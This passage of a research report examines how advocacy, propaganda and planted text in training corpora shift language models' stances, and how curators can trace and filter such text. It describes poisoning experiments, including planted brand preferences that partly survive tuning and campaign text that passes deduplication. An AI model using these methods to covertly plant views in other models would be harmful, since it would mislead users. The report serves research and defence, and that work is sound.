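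MAGIC and the perplexity test also measured how well the model predicted text, which doesn't reveal its stance. An egg producers' essay against cage bans would share much of its vocabulary with welfare text, so training on the essay could lower perplexity on welfare text while moving the model's stance away from the welfare position. Brazilek and Dunn had this problem in their wording experiment until they matched the vocabulary.

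*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) released 26 questions that test a model's moral reasoning about animals. Putting these questions to the three models in the perplexity test would have tested their stance directly and come much closer to testing the claim about values.

The researchers also argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models, with the effect diluted only two to five times. They compare the number of tokens used to train such models with the number used for their own, then allow for developers who give Wikipedia extra weight and repeat it. But the effect they measured came from fine-tuning, where the volunteers wrote half the documents. If each of the 118 sections had 300 tokens (an invented figure) and a developer repeated them nine times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about one token in 47 million.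 The experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain at that proportion.

They also argue that news reports and press releases repeat the same facts and so reinforce the edits. This repetition makes large models more likely to learn the facts, but less likely to learn them because of the edits, since removing one document matters less when more documents contain the same fact.

The researchers have a stake in the study's findings. Gnauck represents the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, whose edits the study assesses. Brazilek's organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), aims to "shift future AIs towards considering the welfare of non-humans", according to CaML's *Compassion in Machine Learning*. The paper discloses that its authors have ties to animal-welfare research organisations. Outsiders can't easily check the work, because the edits and full sets of questions are available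 only on request.

When a summary appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, some readers questioned the campaign. One thought it conflicted with Wikipedia's aim of neutrality, and another pointed to a rule against recruiting editors to influence decisions. Defenders of the campaign replied that the volunteers cite reliable sources and that the rule concerns packing a dispute with supporters. Wikipedia's page history shows readers which account made an edit, but a training corpus normally includes only the article, so the model learns from the added section with no sign that a campaign added it.

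The study is the most direct attempt to trace a real campaign's text into a model. The campaign's volunteers want to tighten a norm by getting people to treat animals better. The same methods would work on text from a group that wants to loosen a norm, but the effect might be much larger or smaller.

### Does attribution find the right text?

All of this assumes that highly ranked documents are relevant for the reason the curator has in mind. Sindlinger and colleagues tested that assumption by removing known text and retraining.

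The researchers chose properties that an automatic search could find in a corpus. Some were grammatical patterns, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each property, they trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the missing sentences very probably explained the difference. Then they checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highest. The models were small, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

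On average, the methods favoured the right sentences, but the results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the target pattern. For "himself" and "herself", the best score was 30%, although a keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best methods reached 35% with one corpus and 26% with the other.

Many of the remaining sentences were less directly relevant. For example, a model could learn something useful for "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts from Wikipedia, about two thirds of the sentences that one leading method ranked highest named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both.

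Removing supporting sentences also reduced factual accuracy less than one might expect. On facts with reasonable support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% when the team removed those sentences. The filter may have missed some of them. But a model can also guess correctly from related text, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite other research suggesting this explanation.

A curator should expect both problems with advocacy, though extending results about grammar and capitals to opinions is an extrapolation. A list of the documents that most influenced a model's answer that "secret recording is fine" will probably include product manuals, news stories and perhaps complaints from employees. Deleting everything on the list would remove a lot of text that doesn't argue for any view, and the model might still learn the view from what remained.

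Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one seed and searched a sample of the corpus, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Some earlier work suggests that larger models may also draw on more abstract similarities.

### Attributing a trait instead of one answer

A single answer represents a model's disposition poorly, because its wording also brings in unrelated subjects. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Standard influence functions linked the reply to training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

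Their alternative uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, so that the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model shows the trait. Kowal and colleagues replaced the gradient of the answer's penalty with the gradient of the activation along this direction, $f_v$:

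$$\text{influence}_v(z)=\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $x$ is a test input. In the revenge example, the top results were now about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and came almost entirely from the harmful half of the training data.

They tested the method by fine-tuning models on mixtures of harmless examples and bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice. They then ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the models. Removal reduced the harmful trait with every dataset, and their method reduced it more effectively than standard influence functions.

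A much faster method skips gradients and measures how far each document's activations lie along the trait direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence functions. In a test on real conversations, a model trained on only the 5% that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and scored 0.8 instead of 2.3 for harmful behaviour on a 100-point scale. But the method sometimes failed when the training text had little obvious connection to the trait, such as mistakes in school mathematics that made a model more malicious in general.

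These experiments examined fine-tuning data and blatant traits such as "evil". Approval of secret monitoring is subtler, and a direction meant to capture it might capture the topic of monitoring instead. Researchers would need to check that the direction responds differently to a vendor's defence of secret monitoring and a trade union's attack on it.

Quirke and colleagues describe another method suited to tracing dispositions. Researchers generate several replies to one prompt, have a language model score each for the behaviour of interest, and trace those scores back to the training data. For the manager whose remote team keeps missing deadlines, the model could score each reply on whether it proposes a hidden screen recorder.

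### Separating advocacy from its topic

An experiment on advocacy needs to distinguish the influence of a document's subject from that of the side it takes and its writer's interest. The Wikipedia study couldn't do this because its comparison text was on other subjects. The researchers considered using earlier versions of the same pages in the MAGIC test but rejected them because the overlap in subject would blur the contrast, although a comparison needs that overlap to separate advocacy from topic.

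In the monitoring example, researchers could collect equal numbers of documents in six groups, matched as closely as possible for length, date and the products they discuss:

- vendors' articles defending secret recording;
- articles defending it by writers with nothing to gain;
- neutral descriptions of the software;
- articles against it by writers with nothing to gain;
- trade unions' articles against it;
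- unrelated text.

They would fine-tune a small model on all six and use MAGIC to score every document. The query should be a matched pair of answers instead of a single one. Sindlinger and colleagues used such pairs to calculate what they call the influence contrast,

$$\Delta(z)=\text{influence}(z,q^{+})-\text{influence}(z,q^{-}),$$

where the two answers differ only in the property under study. Here $q^{+}$ could be "Recording staff screens in secret is acceptable" and $q^{-}$ the same sentence with "unacceptable". Suppose a neutral description scores 0.50 for the first and 0.49 for the second, while a vendor's defence scores 0.60 and 0.30. A ranking by the first answer alone would put the two documents close together. The contrast is 0.01 for the description and 0.30 for the defence, because most of what they share by being about monitoring cancels out.

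The researchers could then compare the average contrast of each group. These figures are invented:

| Group | Average contrast |
|---|---|
| Vendors, in favour | 0.30 |
| Writers with no stake, in favour | 0.26 |
| Neutral descriptions | 0.01 |
| Writers with no stake, against | −0.25 |
| Trade unions, against | −0.27 |
| Unrelated text | 0.00 |

Arguing for the practice adds $0.26-0.01=0.25$ to the score, and being a vendor adds only $0.30-0.26=0.04$. Results like these would suggest that a vendor's article influences the model mainly because it argues for the practice, and that a disinterested writer's favourable article has almost as much influence. A curator would then have little reason to treat an individual article differently because a vendor wrote it, though vendors might still have the most influence overall by publishing far more articles. If the disinterested writers scored only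 0.05, most of the vendors' influence would come from something else in their writing, and researchers could check whether it was the confident wording or the use of product names.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. One backward pass can measure an average, so researchers could combine dozens of matched pairs, with varied wording, into a single query and repeat it with several seeds. Some pairs should have a cautious favourable answer and a blunt unfavourable one, to control for confident wording.

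Attribution scores are predictions, so the last step would be to remove the vendors' articles as a group and retrain. Removing them together would also capture any effect that depends on many articles repeating one message. For comparison, the researchers would retrain other copies after removing an equally large random selection from all the monitoring articles. Quirke and colleagues ran a similar check on biological knowledge that could be misused. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's penalty on a test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. For advocacy, the researchers should ask every retrained copy for its opinion of secret recording and for help with the late team.

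## Checking whether the effect survives later training and reaches chatbots

Few people use base models, so a change that advocacy text makes during pretraining affects most users only if it survives post-training. The animal-welfare experiments stopped before that stage, and the state media experiment included only brief training on instruction examples after its extra training.

### What instruction tuning removed

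Graf and colleagues tested whether the effect survives later training by pretraining small models from scratch with planted text. The text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The model compared two versions of each test answer that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model preferred the version that praised the favoured company, so a model with no preference scores about 50%.

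The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and the planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of their training tokens. The team then gave every model the same instruction tuning, a simple form of post-training, on chat and safety examples that contained none of the planted text. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved towards the favoured company, compared with a model of the same size trained without the planted text.

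| Weights | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

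The share of an effect that survives is

$$\text{share surviving}=\frac{\text{shift after post-training}}{\text{shift in the base model}}.$$

At the highest dose, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and 14% ($2.6/19.0$) in the largest. Only 4% remained in the 709-million-weight model, so the decline with size isn't smooth.

A shift of two or three points could easily be chance in any one model, since it amounts to fewer than two of the 60 test questions. But all 15 tuned models in the table still leaned towards the favoured company, which suggests that a small effect survived.

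Cutting the dose a hundredfold reduced the shift in the largest base model only from 19.0 points to 11.2. Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of training tokens, involved a lot of repetition. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens. If each planted text had 50 tokens, each one appeared about 260 times. The smallest model trained on far less text, so each one appeared about 13 times at the same dose. That may be why the lowest dose shifted the larger base models more.

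The planted text in the table had user and assistant labels, like a chat transcript. The team also tried plain questions and answers without labels, which look more like ordinary web text. These moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, but after tuning the shift was −0.3 points, effectively zero.

This is encouraging for anyone worried about advocacy, but the result concerns a preference between car makers, not a moral norm. Developers have little reason to train a chatbot to prefer Citroën or Renault, while they deliberately train it on how people should treat one another. Post-training might therefore remove more of a moral shift than of a brand preference, or strengthen the shift if the developer's examples match the advocates' views. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and their tuning was much simpler.

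### What post-training does to moral views

Models learn to distinguish between kinds of moral concern before post-training begins. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models and the post-trained version of each. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they found a direction in a model's activations that separated scenarios about it from other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along the direction than a baseline of social convention.

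All seven base models separated posts on all five concerns, though in the weakest cases only a little better than chance. Post-training changed this separation differently in each family of models. It sharpened the separation for care in one Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral, weakened it for all five concerns in one Qwen model, and barely affected it in the largest Llama. The team measured these changes at the layer where the base model had separated posts best, which makes reductions somewhat easier to find than increases.

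These directions also affect behaviour. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activations along one of them, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted accordingly in 68 of 70 tests. But such a direction may represent a moral topic and not a position on it. So although the study suggests that post-training reshapes moral distinctions the model already has, it doesn't show whether an advocate's stance survives that training.

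In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even when they had initially leaned the other way. Post-training can therefore override a stance from pretraining, whether the stance came from advocacy text or other text.

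With more training, the models also became worse at giving the opposing answer when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the opposing view. The researchers then briefly trained one model to match answers to views. Its ability to do this, and to follow instructions to take either side, rose from near zero to over 90%, while it largely kept its trained default. The team cautions that the extra training used wording much like the test's. Still, such a fast recovery suggests that a model's weights can retain a view that no longer appears in its answers.

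Dierking and colleagues also set out the mathematics of an idealised form of post-training that rewards better answers while penalising departures from the base model. If every answer on one side earns $\Delta$ more reward than every answer on the other, then

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ is higher when training pursues reward more strongly.

Suppose vendors' articles raise a base model's chance of calling secret monitoring "fine" from 50% to 75%, or from odds of 1 to odds of 3. If post-training then discourages that answer enough to divide the odds by 20, the chance falls to 13% with the articles and 5% without them, so the 25-point shift shrinks to 8 points. If post-training rewards both answers equally, $\Delta$ is zero and the 25-point shift remains. On this account, advocacy would have the most lasting effect on obscure questions that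 developers never think to cover.

The brand experiment doesn't fit this neatly, because general chat and safety examples removed most of the shift. That experiment used sample answers instead of rewards. The formula also treats each question separately, but training a model on some questions changes its answers to others.

### The same chatbot in two languages

Outsiders can check whether suspect text has influenced a commercial chatbot by asking it the same question in two languages, since they can't retrain it without that text. A model's answers tend to draw more on training text in the language of the question. So if Chinese state media has influenced a chatbot, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

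Waight and colleagues tested this in the fourth of their six studies. They put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants saw both answers in the same language, so they couldn't be reacting to the language. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese. For 191 questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't just more positive about everything when asked in Chinese.

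With a language model as judge, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to China in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The figures for the smaller models from the same companies were 72.6% and 68.8%. These results seem to conflict with those of Graf and colleagues, who found that larger models kept less of an effect after tuning. But the two studies measured very different things, and two pairs of commercial models can't establish a trend.

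The fifth study checked whether the researchers' choice of questions had produced the gap. It used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversation logs and two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Opinion questions are an incomplete test, because half of the Chinese-language political requests in the logs were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and only 30% were for information or an opinion.

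These chatbots had already been through post-training, so whatever causes the gap either survived that stage or arose during it. Live search can't explain the whole gap, because Claude had no web search during these tests. The tests still can't separate the effect of state media from that of ordinary opinion, because people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China's government than people who write in English, even when no official has told them what to write. Waight and colleagues rely on their training experiment to separate the two effects, since scripted news moved a model more than ordinary Chinese web pages did.

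In their sixth study, they looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so that no other country's media would dominate the text. For each country, they put about 134 questions to four models in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

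The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages aren't just more flattering in general. The original pattern also held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison. This second check matters because English-language writers may be especially critical of governments that restrict the press, which would widen the gap even if state media had no effect.

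The result is still a correlation, as the team says, because nobody assigned press freedom to countries at random. Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer, have less text online, or get less attention from developers during post-training. People there may support their government sincerely, or avoid criticising it out of fear. Asking more questions about each country doesn't solve this, since there are still only 37 countries. The cross-country study shows that the pattern isn't unique to China, but the main evidence that state media causes it is the training experiment.

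The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues report that the fourth and sixth studies gave the same results with the models that were newest when the paper came out in 2026. They also ran a small study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, which suggests that public health bodies influence models too. But vaccine schedules are matters of fact, and neither health bodies nor governments are much like a trade association trying to loosen a norm.

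Later training can also have unexpected effects that depend on the language of the question. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models, fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities, by asking them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed claims from the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. A model that passes a test in one language may therefore fail it in another.

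### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that propaganda has reached chatbots comes from NewsGuard. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the claims in another 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in the rest. NewsGuard said that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was flooding search results and web crawlers. The 33% figure doesn't show whether the chatbots got the claims from search results or from crawled text.

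*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the study that found only 5% of answers supporting false claims, was partly a reply to NewsGuard. It objects that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. The last objection is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate figure for debunked claims. Of the 34 answers in the study that cited the Pravda network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's narrow prompts and 20 to similarly specific prompts that the researchers wrote. Only four of the 34 cited it to support a false claim.

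However, the study couldn't isolate the effect of training. The *Additional methodological details appendix* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) explains that every chatbot could trigger web searches automatically. The researchers also based their specific prompts on Pravda stories from February and March 2025, and ran the test on 22 April. Those stories were probably too recent to be in any of the models' training data, so the study doesn't show whether older Pravda articles had any effect through training.

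Audits from 2026 reached very different figures:

- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers.
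- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than previous work suggested, especially when the question is about Ukraine in general. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to its small scale. The choice of questions probably matters at least as much, because a larger sample of obscure questions would only measure the same high rate more precisely. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of answers on subjects that nobody else covers and in 1% of other answers. If one question in a thousand is about such a subject, the overall rate is

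$$0.001\times0.70+0.999\times0.01\approx0.011,$$

or about 1.1%. An audit of obscure subjects and an audit of typical questions could therefore both be right about the same chatbot. Ridl makes a similar point about the original dispute, arguing that the finding about coverage gaps doesn't contradict NewsGuard's.

These figures are poor evidence about training data. GDI blames its results on what the models retrieved, and Demos highlights false material planted on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. A curator wouldn't fix either problem by removing Pravda articles from a corpus.

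The network could still affect training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* raises the possibility that the network's claims reach models through Wikipedia articles that cite it. The network also translates the same material into many languages, and ordinary duplicate removal wouldn't filter out the translations. Nobody in this dispute has measured how much either route affects models.

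### A procedure for testing survival

A developer could use these steps to test whether vendors' articles defending secret monitoring have a lasting effect on a chatbot.

1. Train one copy of a base model with the vendors' articles and another with neutral ones. Give both copies identical post-training, and save a version before and after each stage. Outsiders who have only a published base model and its final version can still compare the two, but they can't tell which text caused a difference.
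2. Test every saved version on the same items. A base model may not answer questions reliably, so use matched pairs of ready-made answers, as in the animal-welfare wording experiment. Calculate the share of the shift that survives. A gap as small as 2.6 points needs about 2,800 items per model to stand out from chance, or fewer if both copies' results on each item tend to agree.
3. Ask the final versions for their opinion, for help with the late team, and for the best case on each side. The last request shows whether post-training has left the model unable to explain a minority view.
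4. Repeat the test in the language of the vendors' articles and in at least two others, and include questions on unrelated subjects. Translate all the answers into one language before anyone judges them, and don't tell the judges which language each came from.
5. Turn web search off, using the developer's programming interface if the public website lets the chatbot decide when to search. Then repeat the questions with search on. The difference between the two runs is the effect of search.
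6. Include some claims that first appeared after the training data ends. With search off, the model can't have learned them, so the rate at which it agrees with them shows how often it would accept a similar claim without having seen it.

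## Choosing a filter, and what each kind catches and misses

If such a test shows that the vendors' articles still affect the finished chatbot, the developer can try to keep them out of the next model's training data with a filter, which is a rule or classifier that removes documents before training. Most developers already use filters, but for other purposes. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), they typically use simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from particular sites or with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content. To remove advocacy, a developer has to adapt these tools or build new ones.

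### Domain lists

The simplest filter drops every page from the websites on a list. It takes almost no computing power because the software only checks addresses, and other people often maintain the list. The German model in *From Data to Device* (2026), for example, used UT1, a public list that covers adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news.

A domain list can reflect motive and coordination, because the people who compile it can investigate who owns a site and whether it belongs to a network. But they can only list sites they have examined, and each entry covers the whole site. Blocking a software vendor's website would remove its installation manuals along with its defence of secret recording. The loss of text that a filter wasn't meant to remove is called collateral removal.

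A list of propaganda sites can miss most of the documents that support a propaganda narrative. The *SWARM* researchers merged four public lists and tested the result on their collection of search results, which trained coders had checked for Russian propaganda narratives. The merged list flagged 15% of the documents but found only 35% of those that supported a narrative, and 57% of the documents it flagged didn't support the narrative in question. It did best on news sites, where it found 41% of the supporting documents, and worst on research institutes' sites, where it found 3%.

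A longer list wouldn't solve this. Of the 251 supporting documents that the list missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe instead. Few curators would block a national newspaper over one commentary. Chinese state text spreads in much the same way, since only about 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. Opinion pieces that a trade association places in ordinary newspapers would be just as hard to block.

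### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

A word-list filter removes any text that contains a listed word. It takes very little compute, but it can't detect a writer's stance, let alone a motive or a coordinated campaign.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned identifiable people. Of the two word lists tested, one consists mainly of sexual terms and the other mainly of slurs. The slur list's most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter using this list would remove racist abuse, but also the memoirs of people who had escaped slavery.

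A vendor's article in favour of secret recording would probably pass both lists, because the vendor would write about productivity and security. A curator could write a new list with terms such as "hidden screen recorder", but the trade unions' articles against the practice contain the same terms. Such a list is useful for finding documents on a subject, but not for deciding which to remove.

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to find a text abusive, based on examples people have labelled. It takes more computation than a word list, though small classifiers are fast. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested three classifiers. Each removed less than 1% of the sentences, and they often flagged different ones. One classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged.

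Perspective, the best-known of the three, will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines what the closure means for researchers who relied on the service. A curator is better off with a classifier that runs on the developer's own computers, because nobody will be able to repeat a filtering run that depended on Perspective.

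Toxicity classifiers assess tone, so they tend to miss professional advocacy, which is usually polite. They may even increase its share of the data. Suppose a corpus has 300 vendor articles about workplace monitoring and 700 angry posts by employees. If the classifier removes a fifth of the posts and none of the articles, the vendors' share rises from 30% to about 35%.

Political content mostly falls outside what these filters look for. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited two word lists and two toxicity classifiers. They then ran 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged through three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, put 22.8% of the sentences it flagged in its "politically sensitive" category. This shows that the four filters weren't screening for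 politics, but it is no reason to delete the sentences.

The filters also removed a lot that people would have kept. Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text may differ. The filters also flagged mentions of some minority groups more often than others.

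### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers remove far more text than the other filters. They compare each document with examples of good writing and drop any that don't resemble those examples closely enough. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two, each on 50,000 good documents and 50,000 random web pages. The good documents came from Wikipedia for one classifier, and for the other from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

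The OpenWebText classifier removed 45% of the sentences. But 69.3% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful were still there afterwards. Removing 45% of the sentences at random would have left about 55% of the harmful ones. So harmful sentences became more common in the remaining text, by a factor of

$$\frac{0.693}{0.55}\approx1.26.$$

This filter raised the concentration of harmful text by about a quarter. The test covered only sentences that mentioned particular people, and it counted a sentence as harmful if another imperfect filter had flagged it. Still, a high quality score doesn't mean a text is harmless. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* similarly notes that harmful examples remain in datasets that developers selected for educational value.

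A page can get a high score from a quality classifier and still be a sales pitch. Nemotron-CC's top quality tier, for example, contained heavily commercial pages. The classifier has no information about who paid for an essay or how many similar essays the same organisation commissioned.

The main drawback of these classifiers is the text they discard, and they may help large models less than developers assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered and filtered Common Crawl text. Models that were large enough and trained for enough steps predicted words best when trained on the unfiltered text. The largest models in the reported comparison had one billion weights, and a model that predicts web text well may not give good advice. But if the result holds for larger models, a developer who finds that a quality classifier favours polished campaigns could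 relax it without losing much.

### Checks on origin and copying

Deduplication software is the only common filter that can detect some coordination from the text alone. The Latvian company Tilde used a program called Onion for *TildeOpen LLM*, its model for 34 European languages. Onion compares runs of five words, as Waight and colleagues did when they searched for state media. It marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of the paragraph's runs had already appeared, and marked a whole document if more than half of it consisted of duplicate paragraphs.

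This takes a lot of computing on a large corpus. Tilde ran Onion separately on each source of French and German text, so a press release that appeared in two sources could be kept twice. There was too much English text to run Onion on, so Tilde relied on the work of the people who had compiled the original datasets.

Copying is also weak evidence of a hidden motive, since newspapers reprint agency stories and campaigners openly paste the same petition. Keeping one copy is fair to everyone because the argument stays in the corpus, but deleting the rest destroys the evidence of how widely someone distributed the text. A curator should first record how many copies there were and on which sites.

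Removing duplicate documents does little against a campaign whose messages are all worded differently. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments passed standard filters about three quarters as often as ordinary ones, and that removing duplicates made no difference.

To establish a motive, someone still has to look up who published a page and who paid for it. At ten minutes per publisher, one person would need about eight working weeks to check 2,000 publishers. That is reasonable for one disputed subject but impossible for a whole corpus.

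### TildeOpen and the removal of whole topics

Tilde tried to remove one government's advocacy from a corpus. Its researchers believe nobody had done this before when training a language model.

Tilde's researchers started with domain lists. Since March 2022, the European Union has prohibited the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and national regulators such as Latvia's media council have restricted more sites. Tilde considers itself legally obliged to exclude them, and it also blocked the Pravda network. But the researchers still found strongly anti-Western content and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian-language text.

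They then sorted the Russian text by topic using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. It treats a topic as a set of words with different probabilities, and a document as a mixture of topics. With 200 topics, the probability of finding a given word in a document is

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{document})=\sum_{k=1}^{200}P(\text{word}\mid\text{topic }k)\,P(\text{topic }k\mid\text{document}).$$

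The software adjusts the probabilities on the right until they fit the corpus, without labelled examples. People only have to look at the main words in each topic and decide which topics to drop, so 200 decisions can cover billions of words.

Tilde dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The finished corpus contained 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so if the dropped documents were of average length, Tilde removed about four billion tokens. That is more than twice as much text as the corpus had in Icelandic before repeats.

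Tilde treated Russian differently because of Russia's laws. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been a crime since March 2022, with sentences of up to 15 years. In December 2022 Russia also expanded its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Tilde's researchers argue that text on these subjects is one-sided because the state punishes people for expressing the opposing view, not because Russian speakers agree. They say the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can express a range of views.

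This is a good argument for acting. A consensus that people can't safely challenge deserves less protection. Tilde also didn't need to decide whether any particular document was true. The researchers cite NewsGuard's disputed figures on the Pravda network, but the legal argument doesn't depend on them.

Latent Dirichlet allocation is hard to defend as a filtering method because it ignores word order. It represents "The war is just, not criminal" and "The war is criminal, not just" identically, so a filter based on it will remove dissenters' writing along with the state media they are arguing against.

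There are many such dissenters, because Russian law doesn't apply to everyone who writes in Russian. Millions of Russian speakers live in other countries, and exiled newsrooms such as Latvia-based Meduza publish in Russian. People in Russia also wrote more freely before 2022. Dropping the history clusters could remove accounts of Stalin's purges, and dropping the LGBT clusters could remove gay Russians' descriptions of their own lives. The filter would then partly serve the Russian law's purpose of reducing the amount of Russian text about gay people that isn't hostile.

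Suppose the corpus contains 900 Russian documents that support the war and 100 that oppose it. Filtering out the topic removes all of them. If Tilde could have removed two thirds of the supporting documents and kept all the opposing ones, the share opposing the war would have risen from 10% to 25%.

Tilde could reply that the model can learn the missing arguments from Ukrainian, Latvian or English text. That probably helps, but models tend to draw more on text in the language of the question, so someone who asks in Russian about the war may benefit least.

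The researchers acknowledge that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums where people discuss public affairs. They also say that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that they haven't tested it for political bias because suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages. Training a second model without the filter would have cost too much. The paper therefore shows that a developer can remove whole topics from a corpus, but not that doing so changed the model's answers.

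### Removing text by its stance

A team of Ukrainian volunteers tried to remove propaganda without dropping whole subjects. Their model, Lapa, is Google's Gemma 3 with further training on Ukrainian text. The project's leader, Yuriy Paniv, explains in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3* that the team started with pairs of propaganda narratives and counterarguments from the fact-checking project VoxCheck. They used other language models to generate more pairs, built a classifier, and removed the training text it flagged as propaganda. They also trained Lapa to answer questions about the narratives with facts.

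A classifier like this can be small. *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets*, from the Lapa LLM team, lists one for scoring how manipulative a text is that has 0.3 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Lapa itself. But scoring 35 billion tokens for manipulation, readability, grammar and educational value took just over two months on 64 powerful graphics processors, roughly twice as long as it would have taken without engineering problems. At the speed of the fastest labelling models described earlier, a better-organised project could use 64 processors to label all 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web pool in about two months.

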